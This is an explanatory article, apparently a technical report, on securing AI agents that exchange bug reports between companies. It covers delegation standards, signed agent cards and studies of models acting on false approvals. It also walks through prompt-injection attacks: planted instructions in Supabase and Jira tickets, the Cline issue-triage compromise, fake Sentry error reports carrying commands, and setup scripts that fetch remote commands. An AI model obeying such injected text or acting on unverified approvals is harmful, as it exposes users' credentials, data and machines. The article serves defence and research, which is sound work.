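The hardest part is probably defining what the agent may do. Nobody can list in advance every step that a task such as "find out why our sessions drop" may require. But ordinary software can enforce a rule about a resource, such as "read-only access to the session records of project 12", even after an attacker has tricked the agent. South and colleagues therefore recommend strict rules about resources as the foundation. A language model would translate a person's instructions into such rules, and the person would review them.

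An agent that receives a request from another organisation would send back its interpretation for approval. The vendor's agent might reply "read-only, project 12, sessions from 1 to 7 November", and Acme could correct this before anyone opened a record.

South and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. A reviewer can miss a subtle mistake in the translation, and prompt injection could make the model write a broader rule than the person intended. The login provider could track which services each agent uses. If the rule applies to the other company's systems, that company also has to enforce it. South and colleagues leave tests of the translation step to future work.

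Several drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, deal with the same problems. An Internet-Draft is a working document that lasts at most six months unless its authors update it. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, whose authors work at companies including OpenAI, Okta and Amazon's cloud business, combines existing standards and adds some rules for agents:

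- Each agent has exactly one identifier and, preferably, short-lived credentials that only it can use.
- The language model never sees the credentials, so prompt injection can't make it reveal them.
- A click on "approve" inside the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorisation. The authorisation server has to issue a grant for it, for example after sending a request to the person's phone.

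The last rule matters for the message from Acme because an agent could truthfully report that someone clicked "approve" while the vendor had no way to check who clicked or what they saw.

By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still some way from becoming a standard. The cross-company exchange the draft recommends was also still a draft in July.

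Individual authors have submitted others:

- Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed that a request for consent should name the specific agent. Their draft expired in February 2026.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, aims for one consistent way to record who acts for whom across different kinds of token. That version was due to expire on 1 November. A related IETF draft adds a signed receipt for each agent in a chain, so that the vendor doesn't have to rely only on the last server's account.
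- Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combines identity across companies, evidence of consent and chains of delegation.
- Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, ties each token to its sender, so that a thief can't use a copy, and narrows the agent's authority when it exchanges one token for another.

These drafts overlap a good deal, and two companies that want delegation today have to agree on the details themselves.

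### What a signed agent card proves

In version 1.0 of A2A, an agent card can carry a signature. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide, the agent checking a card first puts its contents into a standard order and spacing. It then fetches the signer's public key and tests whether the signature matches. The test fails if someone has changed the description or the address since the card was signed.

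A valid signature doesn't show who owns the key. An attacker can write a card for "Acme diagnostics", sign it, and publish the matching key on their own website. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from the software company API7, explains that the verifier also needs a policy on which signers it accepts, how it obtains their keys and how it handles revoked keys. For instance, the vendor might accept only keys from Acme's own domain.

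Even a genuine card doesn't identify the caller, because cards are public and anyone can present a copy of Acme's. Another IETF draft therefore adds key binding, in which the caller proves to the vendor that it holds the private key matching a public key in the card. The vendor still doesn't know whether the agent is good at the skills listed on the card, or whether Acme lets it approve changes.

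### An experiment with false approvals

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, examined how language models respond to approvals that may be false or invalid. In their main example, an agent receives a signed message approving a $100 expense claim, although the company's records show no approval. They describe such a system with three structures:

- The communication structure shows which agents can send messages to which.
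- The authorisation structure lists, for each action, the sets of signers who can approve it.
- The execution structure shows which agents can ask a tool to carry out the action, and whether the tool checks the approval first.

An agent can have a role in one structure and none in another. For example, a relay may deliver an approval that it has no right to sign.

The tool's check is an ordinary program, so a persuasive message can't influence it. Let π be the proof of approval, S(π) the set of different people or systems whose genuine signatures it contains, and 𝒬 the collection of signer sets that may approve the action. The tool accepts π only if

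bound(π) and fresh(π) and Q ⊆ S(π) for at least one Q in 𝒬.

"Bound" means that the signatures cover this particular claim, object, version and action. An approval to raise Acme's limit to 35 seconds therefore can't be used for another customer or setting. "Fresh" means that the proof is within its time limit. The last condition means that everyone in at least one qualified set has signed, and two signatures from the same signer count as one.

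Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the size of the smallest qualified set:

κ = min |Q| over all Q in 𝒬.

An attacker must control one signer to get a false claim through the check if the policy requires only one, and two if it requires any two of three.

The cut is a minimum, so policies with the same cut can carry different risks. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each signer, independently of the others. The attacker can then forge an approval with a probability of:

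- 5% if one signer is enough;
- 0.05² = 0.25% if the policy has two signers and needs both;
- 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.73% if it needs any two of three.

The last policy is nearly three times as risky as the one before it, because the attacker has three pairs of signers to choose from. But it still works when one signer is away.

These figures depend on the signers being independent. If one cloud account holds both keys, a thief needs only that account. Zhu and colleagues also assume that honest signers never sign an unsupported false claim. That seems doubtful when the signers are agents, because one convincing but false test report might persuade two of them to sign even if no key is stolen.

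Each task in the experiments had two versions with the same message to the model. The message's claim was true in one version and false in the other, so the model could not distinguish them. The four models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick, but not all qualified for every experiment.

In one experiment with 48 tasks, each model faced 240 cases in which the claim was false and the proof invalid. Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1% of them and Llama in 54.2%, while GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% and Claude never did. The tool carried out none of these requests because it was programmed to refuse every invalid proof. Without that check, Nemotron and Llama would have carried out the unauthorised action in more than half of their cases.

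The tool refused 257 requests in all. When the models then saw the official record, they chose a safe step every time.

Models also can't detect some flaws that a program can. They can read a date but can't verify a signature by looking at it. Of the ten kinds of flaw Zhu and colleagues tested, only reuse of an out-of-date proof made at least three of the models much more cautious.

Another experiment, with 24 tasks, compared unsigned claims with claims in messages that presented the sender's identity and delegated authority as verified. Only Claude and Nemotron qualified. When messages carried these credentials, Claude chose the protected action on false claims 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 33.3 to 37.5 points more often. The rates for true claims rose by similar amounts, so the credentials made the models readier to act but no better at telling true claims from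 false ones. Some increase is reasonable because authority is meant to be acted on, but a company shouldn't treat its agent's greater confidence as verification of the claim.

This experiment combined identity with authority, so it can't show which mattered. In a follow-up with 60 tasks, a verified identity without authority had no such effect. On false claims, Claude stayed at 0% and Llama at 98.3%, while Nemotron fell from 50% to 0%. But Nemotron's rate rose to 83.3% when the message contained irrelevant information in a similar format, so it may have been reacting to the message's format.

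Zhu and colleagues also varied how many signers the attacker controlled. The table shows how often two models requested the protected action on a false claim.

| Policy | Authority cut | Claude, with 0 / 1 / 2 compromised signers | Nemotron, with 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | 1 | 0% / 40% / 40% | 50% / 66.7% / 73.3% |
| Two signers, both needed | 2 | 0% / 0% / 33.3% | 50% / 63.3% / 70% |
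| Any two of three | 2 | 0% / 0% / 3.3% | 40% / 46.7% / 73.3% |

Claude made no requests until the attacker had enough signers for a valid proof, while Nemotron made many requests without one. But under the two-of-three policy, Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims.

A separate test with Llama on 80 tasks followed the requests through to the tool. Every false claim succeeded when the attacker had enough signers, and none did otherwise. The tool worked as designed in both cases, since it can check who signed an approval but has no access to the facts behind it.

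The route a message took made little difference when its final wording stayed the same. When relays could rewrite messages, the route sometimes mattered a lot, but its effect varied between models. This is a reason to forward the original approval instead of a summary of it.

All the tasks were synthetic, so the study can't show how often real agents make these mistakes. Llama was the only model to qualify for the test on 80 tasks, partly because the entry rules excluded models that behaved too cautiously. An attempt to study all three structures together failed its quality checks. The tool's guarantee also holds only if there is no other way to carry out the action. The signatures don't help if Acme's agent can change the time limit through an old settings page that has no checks.

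### Records from both companies

After a dispute, the companies may have to reconstruct who approved what. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) proposes a "trust-evidence envelope" for this. It starts with a fixed description of the task, the parties and the purpose of the evidence. Each organisation then adds signed statements about the authority it granted, the decisions it made and the actions it observed. Nobody can overwrite anyone else's statement, and a correction is a new entry that refers to the old one.

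Suppose the vendor changes Acme's time limit at 14:03 and Acme revokes its agent's authority at 14:05. Someone who checks a week later will find the authority revoked. The envelope would show that it was still valid when the vendor acted, but the companies have to decide in their policy what the revocation means for earlier actions.

Li and Xia don't think every decision needs such evidence. Acme can keep its own records of what it lets its agent do. Shared evidence becomes necessary when a claim meets three conditions:

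- It depends on records or authority in more than one organisation.
- Someone has to rely on it without letting the other side control both the claim and the evidence.
- It must remain possible to check after a failure, a revocation or a dispute.

The vendor's belief that Acme approved the new limit meets all three.

They also divide the questions about a statement more finely: who issued it, whether anyone has altered it, whether it follows the agreed format, whether the recipient's policy accepts it, whether the evidence is sufficient for the decision, and what legal effect it has. The list doesn't include whether the statement is true. The closest question is whether the evidence is sufficient, which is probably the right one for a company that has to decide before it can be certain.

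Li and Xia warn of "evidence laundering", in which a compromised system signs a false record and the signature makes it look reliable. In one of their scenarios, a customer's system reports that it blocked an action, but the provider's records show that the action took effect. The envelope keeps both accounts but doesn't show which is right. To settle that, the companies need evidence from a source that the party making the claim doesn't control, a way to challenge the record, or a qualified assessor.

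The proposal is conceptual, with no prototype or measurements. The full envelope has seven kinds of component, which seems excessive for a five-second change to a time limit. Li and Xia accept that companies whose existing systems already provide these links don't need another service. A shared ticket with signed entries from both sides might be enough for most software faults.

### What a signature can settle

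The claims in Acme's exchange with the vendor need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Acme's agent sent this message, and nobody changed it | A signature from a key that the vendor already associates with Acme |
| The agent may approve this change | A current delegation from Acme that covers the time limit |
| The modified script fails in 11 of 90 runs | Running the script again |
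| The manager knew that the bill would rise | Asking the manager through a contact the vendor already has |
| Acme's programs never pause for more than eight seconds | Measurements that don't come from Acme's agent |

Cryptography can verify the first two claims if the keys are safe and Acme's authorisation server is trustworthy. For the others, a signature shows only who made the claim. Asking the agent to sign or repeat its statement about the pauses would add almost no evidence that it is true.

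The vendor's logs from before the upgrade may already contain the measurements it needs. With version 4.1's 10-second interval, the gap between signals should never have exceeded 18 seconds. If the logs show gaps of 25 seconds while Acme's programs were running normally, some of those programs were pausing for about 15 seconds, and a limit of 35 seconds is too low.

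## Incoming messages as attacks

Acme's agent was wrong about the eight-second pauses, but it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. An attacker can use the same support channel, and has more options than lying. Suppose a stranger opens a ticket about dropped sessions. It could contain:

- Text that misleads. The ticket blames the server's time limit and includes an invented log as evidence. The vendor's agent is still doing its own job, but it now believes something false and may change the wrong setting.
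- Text that instructs. A sentence in the ticket tells the agent to look up another customer's records and put them in the reply. An agent that complies is working for the attacker.
- Code that does harm when run. The attached script opens a browser session, as promised, and also sends any passwords it can find to the attacker. The agent doesn't have to believe or obey anything unusual, because running scripts is part of its job.

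Running the code is the best way to expose an invented log, but it can also cause damage if the script is harmful.

Text in an incoming message that gives the agent instructions is called prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats text from a web form as a command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by marking which part of a request is data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains why this doesn't carry over to language models. A model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's ticket as one continuous sequence of text, and it can't reliably use a sentence's source to decide how much weight to give it. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) gives the same explanation.

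Bug reports are a particularly hard case because a good one consists largely of instructions, such as "install version 4.2, use these settings and run this script". By contrast, an assistant that summarises emails could, in principle, ignore every instruction in them. In the study by Khatib and colleagues, suggested fixes and reproduction scripts were the features most strongly associated with successful repairs. Using them means changing code at a stranger's request or running a stranger's program. A vendor that refused both would be safer, but its agent would be much worse at finding bugs.

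### Tickets that took over an insider's agent

Supabase hosts databases for other companies. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* describes a demonstration by General Analysis in which a developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. The agent has full access to the developer's database, including tables that no customer may see. An attacker has written one of the tickets and included instructions for the agent to read a table of secret credentials and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. If the agent follows them, the attacker can read the credentials by opening the ticket.

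Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, demonstrated much the same attack on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's ticket system. Atlassian had connected its products to AI tools only a month earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. An attacker with access only to the public support page hides instructions in a ticket. When a support engineer uses an AI tool to process the ticket, the tool follows those instructions with the engineer's permissions and writes internal data back into the ticket.

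Waizel and colleagues also sketch an attack between two companies. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and uses it to request a product improvement. When a product manager answers with an automatic AI reply, hidden instructions make the tool add a link to every open ticket. A tester clicks the link the next day, and the page installs malware. Checking the sender's identity would not have helped much, because the request came from the partner's real account.

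These are demonstrations and an imagined scenario, not attacks on real victims. The researchers work for Cato Networks, which sells a product that can block such tool calls, so they have a commercial interest in emphasizing the danger. But a different group produced the Supabase demonstration, which worked the same way.

Both demonstrations began with routine requests. The developer wanted a list of tickets, and the engineer wanted help with one. Neither request would obviously have triggered the human check on incoming messages in Feng's plan for Kernel. The reading was dangerous because of the permissions the agent already had when it opened the ticket.

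### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. In December 2025 its developers added an AI agent to their GitHub repository to sort and answer new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, its title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan soon noticed the danger. In *Clinejection*, his account of the case, he reports that the agent ran his test code in every attempt on a copy of the repository.

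The sorting agent shared a store of temporary files with an automated job that published a test version of Cline each night. The job held credentials for publishing Cline, which the agent lacked. An attacker who controlled the agent could alter the shared files, wait for the job to use them and steal the credentials, which also worked for the ordinary releases that Cline's users install.

| Date | Event |
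|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the sorting agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly jobs fail in a way that suggests tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials, and he warns Cline |
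| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all publishing credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes an unauthorised version, 2.3.0, of Cline's command-line tool |
| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version and marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid |

Cline had cancelled the wrong credential on 9 February, and the exposed one kept working for another eight days. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours on npm, a public registry that developers install packages from. About 4,000 machines installed it, according to the AI Agent Knowledge Base wiki page *Clinejection*, but a wiki figure is best treated as rough.

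The damage was small. Cline's own program was unchanged, but the package also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that can run commands and open files. The AI Incident Database records that Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that the official advisory rates the incident as low severity, but that an attacker with the same access could have sent harmful code to every developer with automatic updates.

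This was a real attack, but how the attacker got in is still uncertain. Snyk writes that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had found. adnanthekhan is more cautious about the tampering in early February and calls the sorting agent only the most obvious way in.

Cline removed the sorting agent, stopped its publishing jobs from using the shared files and later replaced its long-lived npm credential with short-lived ones. Khan advises letting any future version of the agent read files and use a few GitHub functions, but not run commands or edit anything. He also recommends separate credentials for test releases, which would have kept a thief away from the main product.

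Cline also took 39 days to answer Khan's warning about the agent it had set up to respond to every new issue. It later called its response time "unacceptable".

### False error reports sent to customers

Customers' agents are exposed as well. Sentry is a monitoring service that collects error reports from its customers' programs. Each program submits errors with a key, and a website's key sits in code that any visitor can read. Sentry describes this as safe because the key only lets its holder submit errors, not read them. That was reasonable when engineers read the reports, because an engineer would probably find it odd for an error report to recommend installing an unknown package.

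Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack called "agentjacking" that exploits this. The attacker submits a false error containing a command, formatted like Sentry's own advice on fixing errors. When a developer at the customer later asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the false report from Sentry, mistakes the command for official guidance and runs it with the developer's permissions. The attack combines all three kinds of harmful material: a false error, text that instructs the agent, and code that does the damage.

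In Tenet's controlled tests, the attack succeeded 85% of the time against popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Neither The Next Web's *Agentjacking* nor Muncaster's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives the number of attempts behind this figure. Tenet specialises in protecting AI agents and has released a tool against this attack, so an independent test would be valuable. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that accept false reports. An attacker could reach these organisations, but the count does not show how many have an agent that would run the command.

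According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. This is the most convincing result, and it shows that agentjacking works outside the laboratory, although researchers ran the test. Neither The Next Web nor Muncaster mentions criminal use.

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific piece of text. An attacker can avoid the filter by wording the command differently. Sentry has a point about the cause, though, because a customer's program can produce almost any text when it crashes, so Sentry can't always tell a false error from a real one. Labelling the text as untrusted might not be enough, since the agents in Tenet's tests ran the code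 even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data.

A vendor usually has to accept tickets from anyone, so it has far more potential attackers than a customer does. A customer hears from fewer companies, but one compromised vendor can reach thousands of customers at once, as nearly happened in the Cline case.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent can see private data, it reads content that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out. An agent with only two of them may still misbehave, but it's much harder to use for theft. Support between a vendor and a customer needs all three on both sides:

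| Ability | Vendor's agent | Customer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sees private data | Source code and many customers' logs | Production code, credentials and users' data |
| Reads untrusted content | Tickets, logs and modified scripts | Scripts, proposed fixes and error reports |
| Can send information out | Replies and test results | Replies, and scripts that contact the vendor's service |

Willison advises removing one of the three, and the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to do without. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison approves of it because the limit is enforced by fixed rules that hostile text can't override. OpenAI says hostile instructions can still reach the model and affect its answers.

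A support agent has to send information, because its job is to reply. In the Supabase and Jira demonstrations, the stolen data left through the ticket itself. The agent also has to read the report, and without private data it could do little more than quote the documentation.

A vendor can still use the scoped tokens described earlier to limit which private data the agent sees while it works on a ticket. If the agent can open only Acme's session records when it handles Acme's ticket, a hostile instruction in the ticket can only make it send Acme's records back to Acme. This limit doesn't protect the vendor's source code, which the agent may need for any ticket, and it fails if the sender is an impostor. But it would have stopped the Supabase demonstration, in which a customer's ticket led the agent to a table unrelated to that customer.

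The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it misses other kinds of harm. If an agent can delete records, a single hostile instruction can cause damage even if the agent can't send anything out. The test can also mislead when a company applies it to one agent at a time. Cline's sorting agent, for example, had little worth stealing beyond a key for the AI service. The valuable credentials belonged to another job, which the agent could reach through the shared files.

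### Running a stranger's code in a sandbox

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) show why reading code before running it isn't enough. They built a software project with no harmful code in any of its files and asked Claude Code to get it running. The agent hit a routine error, followed the advice in the error message and ran the project's setup script. The script fetched what looked like a setting from the internet but was actually a command that gave the researchers control of the developer's machine. They could change the command at any time without touching the project.

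Either a vendor or a customer could send the other a reproduction script like this. It is safer for the recipient to treat any such script as possibly hostile and run it where it can do little harm. Hall and Engelbrecht's command would still have run in a sandbox without passwords, customer data or access to internal systems, but it could have stolen almost nothing.

In the worked example, a sandbox can't be completely closed because the script for dropped sessions has to contact the vendor's service and needs a key to open a session. The customer can use a separate test account for this. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that anyone who steals them gains little.

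The customer can also block the sandbox from every network address except the vendor's, but an attacker who can open an account with the vendor could still have files sent there. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor found this weakness in Anthropic's Cowork agent, which could contact only a short list of sites, including Anthropic's own service. Hostile instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to the attacker's account on that service. The customer should therefore keep private files out of the sandbox as well.

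Isolation makes some faults harder to reproduce, such as those that depend on real customer data. Each company must either create a safe imitation of the missing part or accept that some faults won't appear in the sandbox. Output from the sandbox can also mislead an agent outside it. A script inside can print an error message like the one that led Hall and Engelbrecht's agent to take its harmful step.

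### Separating the reader from the permissions

A company can also use two agents. One reads the ticket but can't open the database or change anything. It passes a few facts to the other, which has those permissions but never sees the ticket. If the first agent can pass on only a version number, an error code and a list of session identifiers, an attacker can falsify those values but can't send the second agent instructions.

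This also removes details that nobody thought to ask for. In the worked example, the decisive clue was an eight-second pause while the program processed a large document. A form for reporting dropped sessions would probably not have had a field for it.

The CaMeL system shows how much a defence can reduce an agent's ability to complete legitimate tasks. It bases its rules mainly on the user's original request and strictly isolates whatever the agent reads later. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tested it with five models on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which has 97 office, banking and travel tasks, no more than 0.54% of attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 32% to 52% of the tasks when there was no attack. The other benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 longer tasks in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions that it finds while working. With CaMeL, none of the five models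 completed any of these tasks, even without an attack.

Zhang and Lu were comparing CaMeL with their own system, so they had a reason to favor benchmarks that expose CaMeL's weakness. But with bug reports, as with AgentDyn's tasks, the agent learns what to do next from what it reads. A strict separation therefore suits simple tickets better than difficult ones.

Limiting what an agent's tools can do is a less drastic measure. Supabase recommends giving agents read-only access to one project, which would have prevented the agent in the demonstration from writing the stolen credentials into the ticket. This protection works only if the agent has no other way to send data, such as a web browser. Cato's researchers suggest blocking, or at least flagging, any tool call that creates, adds or edits something. Khan would remove the sorting agent's ability to run commands.

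These limits barely affect an agent that only sorts tickets, but they hinder one that diagnoses faults, because someone else must run the scripts and post the replies. It might be reasonable to let the reading agent request a test that runs in the sandbox and returns only the results. The Cline case shows that the agents and jobs also must not share files that one can alter and another will use without checking.

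### Filters that learn what is relevant

Many companies would prefer to keep one capable agent and remove hostile text before the agent sees it, but it is hard to remove the attack without losing the information around it. In an example from Zhang and Lu, a user asks an agent to send money to a friend but leave enough for an electricity bill. The page with the bill also contains a hostile instruction. A filter called PIGuard detects the attack and blocks the whole page, so the agent guesses that the bill is $100. The bill is actually $156.90, so the agent sends too much.

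ATrust, Zhang and Lu's own filter, looks for relevance instead of malice. Let *q* be the user's request and *E* the collection of text that the system trusts. At the start, *E*₀ = *q*. The system then does the following each time the agent reads something new:

1. A small language model splits the new material into separate pieces of information.
2. It compares each piece with the trusted text so far, and labels it as related or unrelated to the task.
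3. The system drops the unrelated pieces and condenses the others into a short form, Δ*E*ₜ.
4. It adds them to the trusted text, so that *E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ + Δ*E*ₜ, and the agent uses the result to choose its next action.

The last step lets the system accept an instruction that would have looked irrelevant at the beginning. When Zhang and Lu turned this growth off, so that the system compared everything with the original request alone, the share of attacks on AgentDyn that succeeded rose from 3.61% to 14.04% with GPT-4o-mini.

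The results below are for a larger model, GPT-4o, on AgentDyn, which has 560 attack cases.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.80% | 53.33% | 55.52% |
| Repeating the user's request after each step | 31.17% | 63.33% | 56.13% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 1.67% | 10% | 1.46% |
| AuthGraph, which restricts the agent's actions | 2% | 51% | 47% |
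| ATrust | 4.37% | 63.33% | 61.13% |

ATrust let through more attacks than three of the other defences but was the only one that kept attacks rare without reducing the number of completed tasks. On the GitHub tasks, the closest to software support, it cut successful attacks from 18.89% to 1.11%. It also processed only 9% to 16% more text than an agent without a defence.

The filter becomes weaker when the attacker knows about it. With GPT-4o-mini, adding one sentence that vouched for the hostile text raised the attack success rate from 3.61% to 12.11%. Zhang and Lu also tried replacing their small trained filter with Qwen3-Coder, a much larger general-purpose model, but this didn't help. With Qwen3-Coder, 35.06% of attacks succeeded, probably because it was itself vulnerable to the instructions it was supposed to remove. They trained their own model on only 1,030 examples and acknowledge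 that these can't cover the full range of real tasks.

A more basic difficulty is that filtering a bug report by relevance would not remove a hostile reproduction script or an invented log, because both are highly relevant to reproducing the bug. ATrust may well protect a support agent from an instruction to fetch another customer's records, but the agent would still need the sandbox to run the script and its own tests to check the log.

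Even a low success rate can be too high when an attacker can keep trying. Willison points out that filter sellers often advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in security. An attacker can open 20 hostile tickets with very little effort. If each has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

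### How well newer models resist

Most of the models in the ATrust experiments are old. Without any defence, 11.65% of the AgentDyn attacks succeeded against the newest, Kimi-K2.5, compared with 50.19% against GPT-4o-mini. Models released in 2026 appear to do much better still. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in July 2026. Claude Code ran in auto mode, in which automatic checks replace most requests for the user's approval. The test had 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded.

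If the attempts were independent, this result would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the test averaged ten attempts per scenario, and attempts at the same scenario may well have similar outcomes. Counting each of the 72 scenarios once raises the upper limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested, and real attackers will look for others.

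Willison would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem, but he wants more independent confirmation. He worries most about a package whose documentation tells the agent to download files with a hostile tool before running the tests. He can't see how auto mode would catch this. Hall and Engelbrecht had shown a very similar attack on Claude Code in June, a few weeks before the test. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* also includes a video of an attack that compromises Claude Code.

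Such an attack hardly needs prompt injection in the narrow sense. The agent does what its user asked, follows normal instructions and runs a stranger's code, as a careful engineer might. A support agent routinely runs code that strangers send, so it needs a sandbox just as much even if it becomes better at resisting hostile text.

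## Confidential information in outgoing logs and replies

A support agent can give away secrets without any attacker, because a useful reply contains details and some of those details are confidential. In Acme's case, five kinds of information could slip out:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Credentials | The API key in a logged request |
| Personal data | The email address of a person whose document Acme was processing |
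| Trade secrets | Acme's production code, or the name of an unreleased product |
| Other customers' data | Another company's sessions, in a log from a server it shares with Acme |
| Facts that reveal something only in combination | Acme's daily number of sessions and its published price per document, which together suggest its revenue |

Credentials are the easiest confidential information to find because many have a recognisable format, whereas a trade secret can look like any other word. In an example from *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), one agent records that it fixed a bug in the "Titan module", where "Titan" is a confidential codename. A second agent, which has no way to identify the name as confidential, includes this in an email to customers.

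The risk of exposing other customers' data lies mainly with the vendor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers train most language models to talk to one user at a time. If one agent handles several customers' requests in the same conversation history, it can't reliably keep track of which customer may see which information.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how separate web searches can together reveal confidential information. An agent searches twice for a shop's traffic growth in 2020, then searches for something else that involves the figure 15%. Each search looks harmless, but someone who sees all three can guess that the shop's traffic grew by 15%.

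### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, holds that whether a disclosure is right depends on the norms of the setting, not on how secret the information is in itself. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient can properly share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see.

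*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that describe a flow of information: whom the data is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of data it is, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves, such as "in confidence" or "only to diagnose this fault".

Suppose Acme sends the vendor a record of one failed session. The vendor can use it to find the fault, but shouldn't forward it to another customer, or to its own sales team to work out what else Acme might buy. The text is identical in all three cases, so a filter that looks only for forbidden words treats them alike. If it blocks session identifiers, the vendor can't investigate, but if it allows them, another customer might receive them.

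But the theory doesn't supply the norms. Agents that exchange logs between companies are too new to have settled customs, so the two companies have to write down what each may send and for what purpose. Even then, people will disagree about some cases. When Fu and colleagues asked people to check their benchmark's labels for sensitive and necessary information, agreement ranged from 82.5% to 95%.

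### A redacted log that reveals an outage

A filter would miss the problem in this invented case. Acme's sessions run slowly one Tuesday, and its agent asks the vendor's agent why. The vendor's agent sends a log from the shared server, after removing all content and replacing each customer's name with a letter. The log shows that customer F usually opens about 400 sessions a minute, but opened none between 14:02 and 14:47 and then 6,000 in five minutes.

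Acme knows that its rival Borealis uses the same vendor and that Borealis's website had trouble that afternoon. It can now work out that F is Borealis, how long the outage lasted and how much traffic Borealis normally has. *MNC* (2026) describes the same problem with calendars, where deleting words such as "medical" may not help because the pattern of busy times can reveal why someone is busy.

The vendor has broken a norm by the standard of contextual integrity, even though every line was anonymous. Borealis let the vendor record its traffic to run the service, not for a rival to study. If the vendor had already announced the outage on a public status page, the length of the outage would be public, but the traffic figures would still be confidential.

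The vendor's agent should have removed every line about other customers. But the surge at 14:47 slowed Acme's sessions, so an honest explanation still has to say something like "other traffic overloaded the server for five minutes", which tells Acme roughly when Borealis recovered. I think that is acceptable in a human reply, and it is probably acceptable here too, because Acme needs the explanation to rule out its own code and already knows when its sessions slowed down.

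### Two breaches of support data

Companies leaked secrets through customer support long before AI agents handled support requests. Okta, which sells login systems, used to ask customers for HAR files when a login failed. A HAR file records what a browser sends and receives, and it can include session tokens, which keep a user logged in. Anyone who copies a valid token can take over the session without a password.

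Okta reported that an intruder had access to its support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023 and reached files belonging to 134 customers. The intruder used tokens from these files to hijack the sessions of five customers. One of them, BeyondTrust, reported that the attacker tried to use its token within 30 minutes of BeyondTrust uploading its file. A token with a 15-minute lifetime, like the one in the earlier delegation example, might have expired before the attacker tried it.

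The customers had good reason to send Okta their files, but Okta didn't need the live tokens in them to study a failed login. It later advised customers to remove tokens before sharing a file.

The second breach came through a company that many affected customers had never dealt with. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, a chat product owned by Salesloft, to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. Cloudflare, which kept its support cases in Salesforce, reported that the attackers took the text of these cases but not the attachments. It searched the text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which it replaced. Cloudflare had seen no suspicious activity involving those tokens, but told customers to treat any log, token or password they had put in a support case as compromised.

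### When an agent sends the logs

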